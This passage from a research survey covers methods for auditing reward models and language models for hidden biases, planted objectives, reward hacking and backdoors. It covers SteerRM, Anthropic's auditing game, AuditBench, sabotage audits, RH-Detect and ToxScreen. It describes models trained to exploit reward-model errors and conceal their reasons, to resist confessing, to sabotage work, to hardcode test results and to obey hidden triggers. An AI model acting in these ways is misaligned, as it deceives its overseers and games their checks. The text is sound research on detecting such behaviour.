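### Whether suppressing a feature confirms the diagnosis

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, look for features that represent Markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists. They start with 500 pairs of answers that have the same wording, one with Markdown and one without, and score each feature $j$ by

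$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar\mu_j$ is the average increase in the feature when Markdown is present, $\bar\sigma_j$ is how much that increase varies between pairs (both rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A high score means that the feature responds to Markdown strongly and consistently. The researchers set the top ten features to zero and test the reward model on RM-Bench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers in different styles.

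The correct answer has better formatting in the benchmark's easy comparisons, the incorrect answer does in the hard ones, and both have the same formatting in the normal ones. The table shows average accuracy for six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. The results in the last column come from subtracting the mean difference $v$ instead of suppressing sparse features.

| Comparison | Unmodified | Ten features suppressed | Mean difference subtracted |
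| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% | 41.7% |
| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% | 52.1% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% | 60.8% |

Suppressing the ten features lowered accuracy on the easy comparisons, where formatting had helped the judge, and raised it on the hard ones, where formatting had misled it. Accuracy barely changed on the normal comparisons, where formatting was equal. We would expect this pattern if the features carry a preference for formatting, whereas general damage to the model would probably have lowered accuracy on the normal comparisons too. The gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank only from 42 points to 30. Other features may carry the rest of the preference, or the well-formatted answers may also differ in ways besides Markdown, such as length.

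Subtracting the mean difference pushed accuracy on the normal comparisons close to chance. This comparison doesn't establish Sun and colleagues' conclusion that effective debiasing requires sparse features, because they subtracted the full difference at every target layer, whereas *Inside the Unfair Judge* steered one layer and limited the strength so that the ranking of the answers stayed largely intact. On one Skywork model, the subtraction cut easy accuracy from 88.9% to 20.8% and raised hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5%. The subtraction seems to have been too strong, since the model then mostly chose the plain answer whether or not it was correct.

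Suppressing a feature does not confirm a diagnosis if other edits would have produced the same result. Rebuilding the activations with the autoencoder changes the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points at the layers used, even when no feature is set to zero. The baseline for suppression should therefore be a model whose activations are rebuilt but not otherwise edited. Suppressing random features is another useful control, as the paraphrase results in *Preference Instability* showed.

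Sun and colleagues' check on the number of pairs happens to provide something similar. With 50 pairs, the method selected ten features for the Skywork model, only three of which matched the original ten. Suppressing the new set raised hard accuracy by 0.8 points and lowered normal accuracy by 4.6, whereas suppressing the original set raised hard accuracy by 9.2 and lowered normal accuracy by 0.8. So the result depends on finding the right features. With 100 pairs, six of the ten matched, but hard accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, which suggests that a few of the missing features produced most of the original gain.

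Even a well-controlled result shows only that the score depends on the features, not what they represent. An automatic labeller described one of the selected features as "terms related to software installation and usage instructions". The text that activated it most contained headings and code blocks, so it could be responding to the markup, the subject or both. An auditor searching the labels for "formatting" would not have found this feature.

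Finding the features in a model isn't enough to diagnose bias either, because all six reward models share a base and many features but depend on those features to different degrees. Sun and colleagues took the features found in Skywork and suppressed them in another model, Tulu. Hard accuracy rose by 28.4 points, but normal accuracy fell by 10.4, so the features apparently also helped Tulu judge content. In a third model, hard accuracy rose by only 1.3 points.

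Sun and colleagues also tested politeness by having a language model add phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 pairs. This lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing the politeness features raised it to 66.0%. These changes amount to only nine and ten pairs, respectively, and the researchers had planted phrases in the answers rather than a preference in the judge.

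To confirm a planted list bias, an auditor would need to suppress the same features in both the variant and its clean sibling, and count only how much more the variant's scores for bulleted answers drop than the sibling's.

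## Audits of policies taught to exploit known reward-model errors

An auditor who can't examine a judge may still have access to a policy trained on the judge's scores. But the policy's behavior is imperfect evidence of the judge's preferences.

### When a judge's bias doesn't reach the policy

Two of the CHERRL policies never learned their planted bias, probably because the rewarded behaviour was too rare. Even a long training run may not help if the behaviour is rare enough. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues' policies wrote eight responses to each of 64 prompts at every step, or about 307,000 responses over 600 steps. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of putting triple spaces between its words in any given response would have a 74% chance of never doing so in such a run. A reward model that gives higher scores to triple spaces, as Skywork does on some topics,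 would then have no examples to reinforce.

For training to increase a behaviour, the judge also has to reward it, not just fail to penalise it. These policies' flattery of users didn't grow because the reward models used in training gave about the same scores to responses that adopted a user's wrong suggestion as to responses that didn't (the difference ranged from −0.21 to +0.18 standard deviations). Two larger reward models, which served as the standard of true quality, scored the responses that adopted the suggestion 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower, so the training judges were badly wrong not to penalise them.

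Different policies can also learn different things from the same judge. Wang and colleagues use "rent" for the part of a training score that the two larger reward models don't support. To measure how much rent came from formatting, they stripped the formatting from responses and scored them again. Formatting accounted for 35% of the rent Qwen policies gained from the Qwen reward model, but only 8% of the rent Llama policies gained from it.

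Their overall measure is the capture index,

$$\text{CI} = 1 - \frac{\Delta z_{\text{gold}}}{\Delta z_{\text{proxy}}},$$

where $\Delta z_{\text{proxy}}$ is the rise in the training judge's average score and $\Delta z_{\text{gold}}$ is the rise in the larger models' average score, both in standard deviations. It is 0 if the whole gain is real and 1 if none of it is. At the end of training it was between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on the pairing of policy and judge. In one run it grew from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, so an early audit would have found much less to report.

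The index measures how much of the gain reflects no improvement in quality, not the share of the judge's biases that the policy picked up. It also misses some errors, because both of the larger models belong to the Skywork-V2 family and the index counts any bias they share with the training judge as quality.

A model doesn't always learn to cheat, even when cheating earns full reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could "solve" by overwriting the function that tests its code. The model learned to do this in every run on hard problems but in only 60% of runs on easier ones, probably because honest solutions were already earning rewards.

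A policy's habits can also come from sources other than the judge. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that in most of the model lineages it measured, sycophancy was already present before post-training, and later stages increased or decreased it. Sycophancy in a policy is therefore weak evidence that the judge rewards it. The policy's earlier checkpoints can help identify the source. For Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, the previous training stage predicted the questions on which the final model would give way most under pressure with a precision of 0.90. A sibling model from the same base predicted them with a precision of only 0.50.

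A test of policy audits therefore needs an answer key based on what the policies do rather than what their judges prefer. The simplest way is to directly teach a policy to exploit a judge's errors and check that it exploits them.

### A game with 52 invented biases

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known audit of this kind. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that presented all 52 as fact, then trained it further to exploit 47 of them. They also trained it never to admit why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

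As a check, the researchers did not reward the model for exploiting the other five biases, although it had read about them. It exploited them anyway, along with new errors that the researchers described to it during testing. The 52 behaviours share only the fact that reward models supposedly score them highly, so Anthropic concluded that the model had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

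Next, a red team gave the model to four blue teams, who knew something was wrong with it but not how it had been trained. The teams had different levels of access to the model and to a representative sample of its training data, and one team got no data. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To answer correctly, a team had to attribute the behaviour to reward-model errors and identify the 52 biases.

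Three of the four teams succeeded. The team without training data failed.

The teams chatted with the model and catalogued its quirks, and they asked it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the opening of its answer as a private note about what to leave out, and the model sometimes continued by mentioning reward models. The breakthrough came when teams found the few training documents about reward-model biases. They could then read the list of biases in those documents or ask the model for everything it knew on the subject.

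On the best-performing team, one researcher found the training documents about reward-model biases in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse autoencoder features that became active. One of these features also responded to training text about reward-model biases. Anthropic later found the documents equally well with an ordinary semantic search of the training data, using the same sentence as the query, so the team's result may not show that the method extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

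The autoencoder was more useful than semantic search in a harder case, where an auditor starts from the omelette recipe and wants to know why it contains chocolate. Semantic search only finds more recipes. Some of the autoencoder features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model biases, and switching them on and off showed that they helped cause the chocolate to appear.

### What four teams can show about recall

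Three of the four teams succeeded, which gives a wide Wilson interval of 30% to 95%. All four examined the same model, so the interval applies only to teams' success rate on that model, and the game provides only one case for estimating how often such audits uncover a planted objective.

The documents listed the 52 biases together, so a team that found the documents learned nearly all of them at once. The biases therefore do not count as 52 separate cases. Estimating recall requires many models with different planted behaviours, such as the 56 that Sheshadri and colleagues built for *AuditBench*.

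The game has no false-positive rate, since there was no clean model for a team to accuse.

The difference between the teams is also hard to interpret. Every team with access to the data succeeded and the one team without it failed, but that team may have been weaker in other ways. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and notes that in real life there may be no small set of documents that explains everything. That caveat is important for judge bias, because a policy trained on $r_{\text{list}}$ receives higher scores for bullets, but its training data contains no description of this bias.

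### An open copy on Llama

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They used the same documents but simplified the second stage. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, and a classifier counted the biases that both applied to the prompt and appeared in the response. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the responses with the highest counts over those with the lowest.

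This second stage made the model exploit both the biases it was trained on and the held-out ones more often. The model had already read about all of them, so reading alone can't explain the increase. This strengthens Anthropic's interpretation of the original model. Fine-tuning on high-scoring responses alone generalised less well, so whether a planted model acquires the general aim depends on the training method.

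In a third stage, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to resist questioning. An automated interviewer built on Claude then tried to get it to mention reward-model biases in 100 conversations per setting. The success rate was close to zero, even when the interviewer was told what the biases were.

Two less direct methods also failed. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it complete a description of an assistant's strange behaviour. On Anthropic's original model, these revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples respectively. On the Llama copy, both rates were near zero in 100 samples each. A true rate of 1.2% would produce no successes in 100 samples about 30% of the time, so only the completion method's result is clearly different from the original.

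In all these failures, the model did not confess to its habits, but the habits were still visible because the third stage barely changed how often it exploited the errors. In one published conversation, an answer about photosynthesis gives an efficiency of 3.5% and then restates it as odds of 1:28. Other habits include adding country populations in brackets and recommending films. An auditor who compared a few hundred answers with those of ordinary Llama would probably notice some of these. That wouldn't win the auditing game, which requires finding the cause, but it might be all that someone checking a policy for bias wants to know.

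### How specific is the feature?

Since questioning had failed, Sheshadri and colleagues examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama. They summed each feature's activation at the start of the assistant's turn across all the prompts in their preference data, then examined the top 20 features. One of these, feature 30277, was active when the model inserted a population figure, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote. It was also active on the training documents that described the biases.

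One feature that covers such different habits could be a sign of a shared cause, but in the original Llama it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and also to text about machine learning. An auditor who saw it active in an answer about chemistry would learn nothing about bias. The researchers also knew what they were looking for when they picked it out of the 20. They didn't run an auditing game, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team in one.

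A simple control would be to have the original Llama process the same quirky answers. If the feature is just as active there, it responds to the text itself, perhaps to numbers and lists, and not to anything added by the training. Calculating the feature's false-positive rate would also require measuring its activation on answers without any bias.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) do give one in *Split Personality Training*, for a different white-box method on the same model. They trained a small set of extra weights that they switch on after the model answers. The model then reviews its answer as an "honest persona" and passes or fails it. The training examples contained none of the 52 biases. Half of the test responses showed a bias.

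| Reviewer | Biased responses flagged | Clean responses flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The planted model, without extra weights | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Original Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| Honest persona, weights active throughout | 96.6% | 4.7% |
| Honest persona, weights active only during the review | 78.0% | 8.5% |

The honest persona in the table was trained on examples written by the original Llama. A version trained on examples from the planted model gave almost the same result when the weights were active throughout, but it flagged 22% of clean responses when the weights were active only during the review.

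Dietz and colleagues tried two to four review prompts for each version and reported the best, which makes the figures somewhat too high. They trained each version once.

The original Llama flagged 46.1% of the responses that displayed a bias, even though it knew nothing about the biases. This is evidence against their other argument, that an outsider can't recognise the exploitation because the biases are fictional. The honest persona's advantage is large, but part of it may come from training as a reviewer. Giving the original Llama the same training and having it review the same text would show how much comes from that training and how much from access to the planted model's knowledge.

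Another approach compares what the planted model and its base model expect to come next in ordinary text. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, calculate

$$\Delta^v(\mathbf{x}) = \ell^v_{\text{FT}}(\mathbf{x}) - \ell^v_{\text{B}}(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\ell^v(\mathbf{x})$ is the score (logit) that a model gives to token $v$ after text $\mathbf{x}$, for the fine-tuned model (FT) and its base (B). At each position they record the tokens with the largest increases, then list those that come up most often. In models with planted reward-model biases, one pass turned up tokens related to about a third of the biases. The auditor needs the base model and both sets of logits, but no training data and no suspicion about what to look for. How impressive a third is depends on how many of the same biases would seem to match the tokens from an unrelated fine-tune.

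### Automated auditors

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but software agents can repeat it from the same starting point. Anthropic researchers describe three such agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025).

The first, an investigator, can chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the original game in 13% of attempts. Its main weakness was fixating on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If attempts were independent, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time, so the combined system still wasted a lot of effort.

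The researchers had also used this game while developing the investigator agent. They took measures against overfitting, but both rates may still overestimate how well it would do on a new model. Semantic search and interpretability tools contributed most to the agent's successes, which fits the experience of the human teams.

The second agent builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher has named. In 88% of runs, its test separated a model with the planted behaviour from one without it, and the failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours. However, the agent is told what to look for, and a single success rate doesn't give recall and false positives separately.

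The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything concerning. Seven of the 10 planted behaviours (95% Wilson interval 40% to 89%) appeared among its many suspicious transcripts, but a person still had to read those transcripts.

Anthropic also used the investigator and the third agent on models without planted behaviours. In Claude Opus 4, the agents found a tendency that the researchers call the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. This shows that the agents can find something unexpected in an ordinary model, but it doesn't measure their recall or false-positive rate.

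Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) added clean controls to a later auditing game in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and did not train two others to do so. An agent generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to classify the five models. He classified all five correctly. He was more than 97% confident in his accusation against each saboteur and less than 50% confident in each accusation against a benign model. Because there were only two benign models, the interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0% to 66%.

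The agent's own reports identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts correctly, but they had little effect on averages over thousands of conversations, many of which showed unrelated bad behaviour. The benign models also behaved erratically, so their averages were similar. The auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An audit for judge bias could also miss a rare habit by relying on averages, although sabotage is very different from a preference for bullet points, and these models weren't trained to hide their sabotage.

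### Flagging single responses

Other detectors judge each response separately, and a model-level audit can build on those verdicts. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that satisfies a score without doing the intended task. They gave six language models 5,021 task prompts, each with one response, and asked how likely each response was to be a hack. They did not train the models further. The table shows the five models that covered every dataset. Accuracy and false-positive rates use a threshold of 50%.

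| Detector | AUC | False-positive rate | Accuracy, style gaming | Accuracy, evaluation gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 95.3% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 91.3% | 86.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 90.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 66.2% | 85.6% |

Nearly half of the cases involve cheating on a check, such as hardcoding the expected answers, changing the tests or replacing the grading function. These are mostly coding loopholes, and a reader who understands the code can see that the task wasn't done, which a reader can't tell just from seeing a list in place of a paragraph.

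Style gaming, with 2,261 cases, is closer to judge bias. In the benchmark's example, a recommendation letter earns points for positive words, and the response uses excessive superlatives. But when the task states the scoring rule, the detector's input includes the bias to look for. That information would be missing for a policy trained on a reward model with an unknown preference, so accuracy would probably be lower. Sycophancy appears in the benchmark only as multiple-choice questions, which this test didn't include.

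Performance also varied between datasets, which the averages don't show. On two collections of long transcripts in which models use tools, the four best detectors in the table were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and their recall was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. The tasks, the kinds of hack and the length of the transcripts all differ between these groups, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

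Wong and colleagues tested detectors on hacks that emerge during training. Besides the coding problems, they built two settings where the rewards resemble those of a biased judge. In one, a medical chatbot earns full reward for agreeing with a physician and half reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the other, a policy writes short biographies and earns rewards for accuracy, quality and the number of facts. It learns to invent facts.

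The audits compared probes on the policy's activations with prompted language-model judges, setting each detector's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on validation data. The judges gave only whole-number scores, so their thresholds couldn't always match that rate exactly. In the coding setting, for example, one available threshold gave 3.5%. The probes' training and validation data came from other tasks, so their false-positive rate on the policy's own responses could have differed.

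For the biographies, the probe's recall was 68% on the dataset used to train it, but about 30% on the hacks that emerged during the policy's training. The invented facts may have differed from the probe's training examples. Policies can also learn to evade a detector when being flagged reduces their reward. When Wong and colleagues used their best version of each detector to discourage invention, the judge cut the hacking rate by 86.2 percentage points and the probe cut it by 9. In the medical setting, the judge cut it by 23.2 points and the probe by 22.4. These reductions depend on how the researchers used each detector as well as what it detected, so they don't measure the judge's recall.

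A recall of 30% may be enough to identify a badly affected policy. Suppose the false-positive rate really is 5%, and a policy invents facts in 80% of its biographies. The probe would flag 25% of them, compared with 5% for a policy that never invents facts, and 100 responses from each policy would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the policy invents facts in only 5% of its biographies, the probe would flag 6.25%, and the auditor would need more than 5,000 responses from each policy to detect the difference four times out of five.

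## Comparing audit tools across many planted models

The auditing games described so far used one or a few planted models. *AuditBench* has 56, enough to try many tools on the same cases. It involves no judges, but training with a biased judge could easily produce two of its behaviours, flattery and deference to users.

### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from a company called Nexus Research. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many ordinary answers. Others appear only in particular situations. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally, and another slips exploitable flaws into the reward functions it writes.

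The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

In a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that, when questioned, document-trained models confessed to their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on 9%. To make the audits harder, they trained the models not to confess, using two methods. For both, an automated interviewer collected confessions and a language model rewrote them to remove anything revealing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it worked better. Combining 14 behaviours,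 two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gives 56 models.

The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in each experiment it gets at most one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them matches the answer key. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 setups (chat alone, or chat plus one of 12 tools), so each success rate below comes from 896 runs.

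| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it gives the agent | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, operated by the agent | Answers whose opening the agent wrote, messages the model writes in the user's place, or continuations of raw text | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | A batch of continuations of varied texts | 58.0% |
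| Scaffolded user sampling | A batch of messages written in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | A batch of answers with varied openings | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | The 50 most suspicious conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Answers given while a direction for honesty is added to the activations | 22.3% |
| Four other white-box tools | See below | 38% to 39% on average |

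The last figure is a calculation from the published averages for each training method. The four tools are:

- steering along a direction derived from answer openings that tend to draw out confessions;
- sparse autoencoder features;
- the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words they would predict if the network stopped there;
- activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

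"Scaffolded" means a helper model writes 20 or 100 different prompts at a time and the tool returns all the results. Scaffolding made a large difference. When the agent had to write each prompt itself, the same three techniques gave no advantage over ordinary chat.

Part of the gain may come from the agent reading more output. Tool outputs don't count toward the 25,000-token budget, so the agent can read 100 responses from one call to a scaffolded tool while using little of it. A scaffolded version of ordinary chat would separate this effect from that of text completion or prefilling, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

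The 896 runs also cover only 14 behaviours, and runs on the same behaviour tend to have similar results. Chat alone identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs but rarely identified the favouritism toward Anthropic researchers. Small differences between tools may therefore depend on which behaviours the researchers happened to plant. Petri's overall deficit of 4.6 points amounts to about 41 runs, and on animal welfare alone it succeeded in 23 fewer runs than chat did.

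### Documents are easier to recover than demonstrations

Scaffolded text completion ranked first because of its results on the document-trained models, where it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the transcript-trained models. This makes sense because the document-trained models were trained on raw text about PRISM-4, and the tool works by having them continue raw text.

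White-box tools clearly helped in only one of the four groups, the document-trained models with SFT. In that group, chat alone succeeded in 40.2% of runs, and the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%. That average includes honesty steering, which was 11 points worse than chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. On transcript-trained models with SFT, the success rate was about 34% with or without white-box tools. On the KTO models, the white-box tools did worse than chat on average, by 3.5 points after document training and 3.8 points after transcript training.

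The transcript-trained KTO models were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2% across setups. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone. The best tool beat it by only 2.1 points, a difference that chance could easily produce with 224 runs per tool.

A tool that fails on average can still be useful for a particular behaviour. One group of models expresses scepticism when users discuss specific AI legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on the document-trained SFT version. Sparse autoencoder features about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, neither of which requires access to the model's internals.

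No white-box tool helped uncover the favouritism toward Anthropic researchers, but scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained SFT model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. When the models wrote messages in the user's place, they often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

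### Flattery and deference to users

The flattery models always flatter the user "in a sensible and appropriate way". The agent reliably identified the flattery through ordinary chat, because it appears whatever the subject.

Deference is harder to find. These models agree with users who are mildly wrong and affirm even egregious errors, but an auditor who never says anything false won't see this. Across all four versions, the agent identified deference in 17 of 64 runs (27%) with chat alone and in 41 (64%) with Petri's transcripts. Petri holds conversations of up to 15 turns, which gives the model more chances to defer. Its standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, so it might do better with scenarios written to test for deference. Sheshadri and colleagues also used deference to tune their tools, so these rates may be somewhat inflated.

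An agent looking for sycophancy can also mistake another planted behaviour for it. One group of models becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents interpreted it as sycophancy and failed to name the planted behaviour.

Even without clean models, researchers could use the existing runs to check how often the agent guesses flattery without much evidence. They could grade its guesses about unrelated models, such as those with the flawed reward functions, against the answer key for flattery.

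### When the agent has evidence but doesn't use it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, a language model reads all of a tool's output and makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In the other, a model that knows the behaviour checks whether at least 10% of the individual outputs point strongly to it. Some tools that did well in these tests were little help to the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

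**The agent doesn't use the tool enough.** In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never called it. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposed certain behaviours in the document-trained models, but an agent operating the tool itself found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

**Misleading output distracts the agent.** Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents that had only chat. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to check ideas from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Chat-only agents almost never raised these ideas. The agents with summaries therefore missed behaviours that ordinary conversation would have revealed. Honesty steering has a similar problem, because the steered models often confess to misconduct they don't engage in.

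**The agent can't work out what the evidence means.** Some models hardcode the expected test results when they can't solve a programming problem. The sparse autoencoder found a feature closely related to this behavior, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested the model on an impossible problem.

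The second test without the agent is easy to pass, since recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than guessing the behaviour from the evidence. For sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles, the tests without the agent also use a single prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent receives results from 50 prompts. Part of the gap for these tools could therefore come from the extra material the agent has to read.

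A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model, might close some of the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve. The ranking of tools in AuditBench therefore applies to Haiku 4.5, and a tool with dense, technical output could rank higher with a more capable agent.

### An accidental quirk and the missing controls

Sheshadri and colleagues never ran the investigator on an unmodified model, so AuditBench gives recall with ten guesses but no false-positive rate. They used plain Llama only to measure how often each behaviour occurs at baseline and to check for side effects.

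Adding this control would take only 208 runs (16 audits of plain Llama with each of the 13 setups), compared with the 11,648 already in the benchmark. A better control would be a model with the same PRISM-4 training, including the training against confessions, but with only ordinary conversations in place of the planted behaviour.

The side-effect checks show why the control's training should match that of the planted models. The researchers searched 11,060 transcripts from their first set of models for behaviours they hadn't planted. In 2,240 of them (20.3%), the model finished its answer and then wrote a reply from the user. All but five of these transcripts came from KTO models. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer.

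A detector that only separates trained models from plain Llama could have scored well on the KTO models by detecting the invented replies. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false positives.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares AuditBench models with an unmodified one. It tests for a named behaviour by training a model to show it while updating only 3% to 25% of its parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should start showing it more readily than one that doesn't. The method distinguished seven of AuditBench's smaller models, built on Qwen3-14B, from the original Qwen3-14B. If the researchers update too many parameters, the difference disappears,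 presumably because any model can then learn the behaviour. The study also includes pairs of models that differ only in whether they have the hidden behaviour.

### ToxScreen: finding a trigger among 24,000 tokens

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with matched clean models for a narrower task. It includes about 800 models trained with backdoors, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In three kinds of attack, a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, or respond very negatively. In a fourth, the model becomes negative whenever a particular person comes up. Each configuration also has a clean model trained on the same kinds of data without the poisoned examples.

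The auditor knows which bad behaviour to look for and has the model's weights, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. This is almost the reverse of AuditBench, where the agent has to work out what the behaviour is.

The most successful method is a simple search. It takes about 24,000 random tokens, adds the real trigger to the list, and inserts each candidate into about 150 test prompts. It ranks the candidates by attack success rate, the share of prompts on which the bad behaviour appears. Across 28 combinations of model and attack, the real trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the real one. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave without any backdoor.

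Recall of 14 out of 28 has a Wilson interval of 33% to 67%, but an auditor couldn't expect this recall in practice. The search can only find the trigger because the researchers put it on the list of candidates and inserted the candidates where the trigger had appeared in training. A real auditor would have to guess both the trigger and its position, and a list of manageable size is unlikely to include a trigger of several words.

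Some of the failures may have occurred because there was little to find. The strongest sentiment backdoor worked on only 5% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the largest one. Such cases shouldn't count as misses, just as the CHERRL policies that never learned their bias shouldn't.

False detections were common in some models. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a backdoor for harmful requests, the median random token had an attack success rate of 53%. An auditor who flagged every token above 30% would have falsely flagged at least half of the random tokens. In a Qwen model trained to mislabel harmful messages, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place rank there is not evidence that the tool detected it. In another Qwen model, 344 candidates ranked above the trigger.

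These figures describe tokens within poisoned models. Hughes and colleagues don't give an overall false-detection rate for either tokens or clean models, but they report that the clean models had no outliers comparable to the strongest triggers. If they set a fixed rule for raising an alarm, they could use those clean models to calculate how often the search wrongly flags a model as poisoned.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues look at how the behaviour depends on the weights. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be the strength of the model's internal refusal direction for input $x$ and weights $\theta$. They calculate

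$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \|M\|_{\text{op}}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

$M$ describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on refusal, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest such effect. The ratio $\rho(c)$ compares $\sigma_1$ with and without candidate $c$ in the prompt. When the model refuses a request, $\sigma_1$ should be large. A trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so it should give a low ratio, while an ordinary jailbreak should give a higher one. For attacks on sentiment, a sentiment direction replaces the refusal direction.

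Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 reportedly removes most of the false detections and retains nearly all the real triggers. But the study gives no counts, and it plots the real triggers as one average per model size, so we can't tell how many individual triggers the filter would discard. The methods section sets the threshold at 0.70, but the results use 0.80. If the threshold was changed after seeing the results, that would make the filter look better than it is.

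An apparent false alarm can be a real effect of the training. Hughes and colleagues trained models to have a backdoor triggered by various phrases for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe". In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. A planted bias toward bulleted lists could spread in the same way to numbered lists or headings, and a grader with a narrow answer key would then count a correct report of the wider bias as an error.

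### Comparing a model with its base

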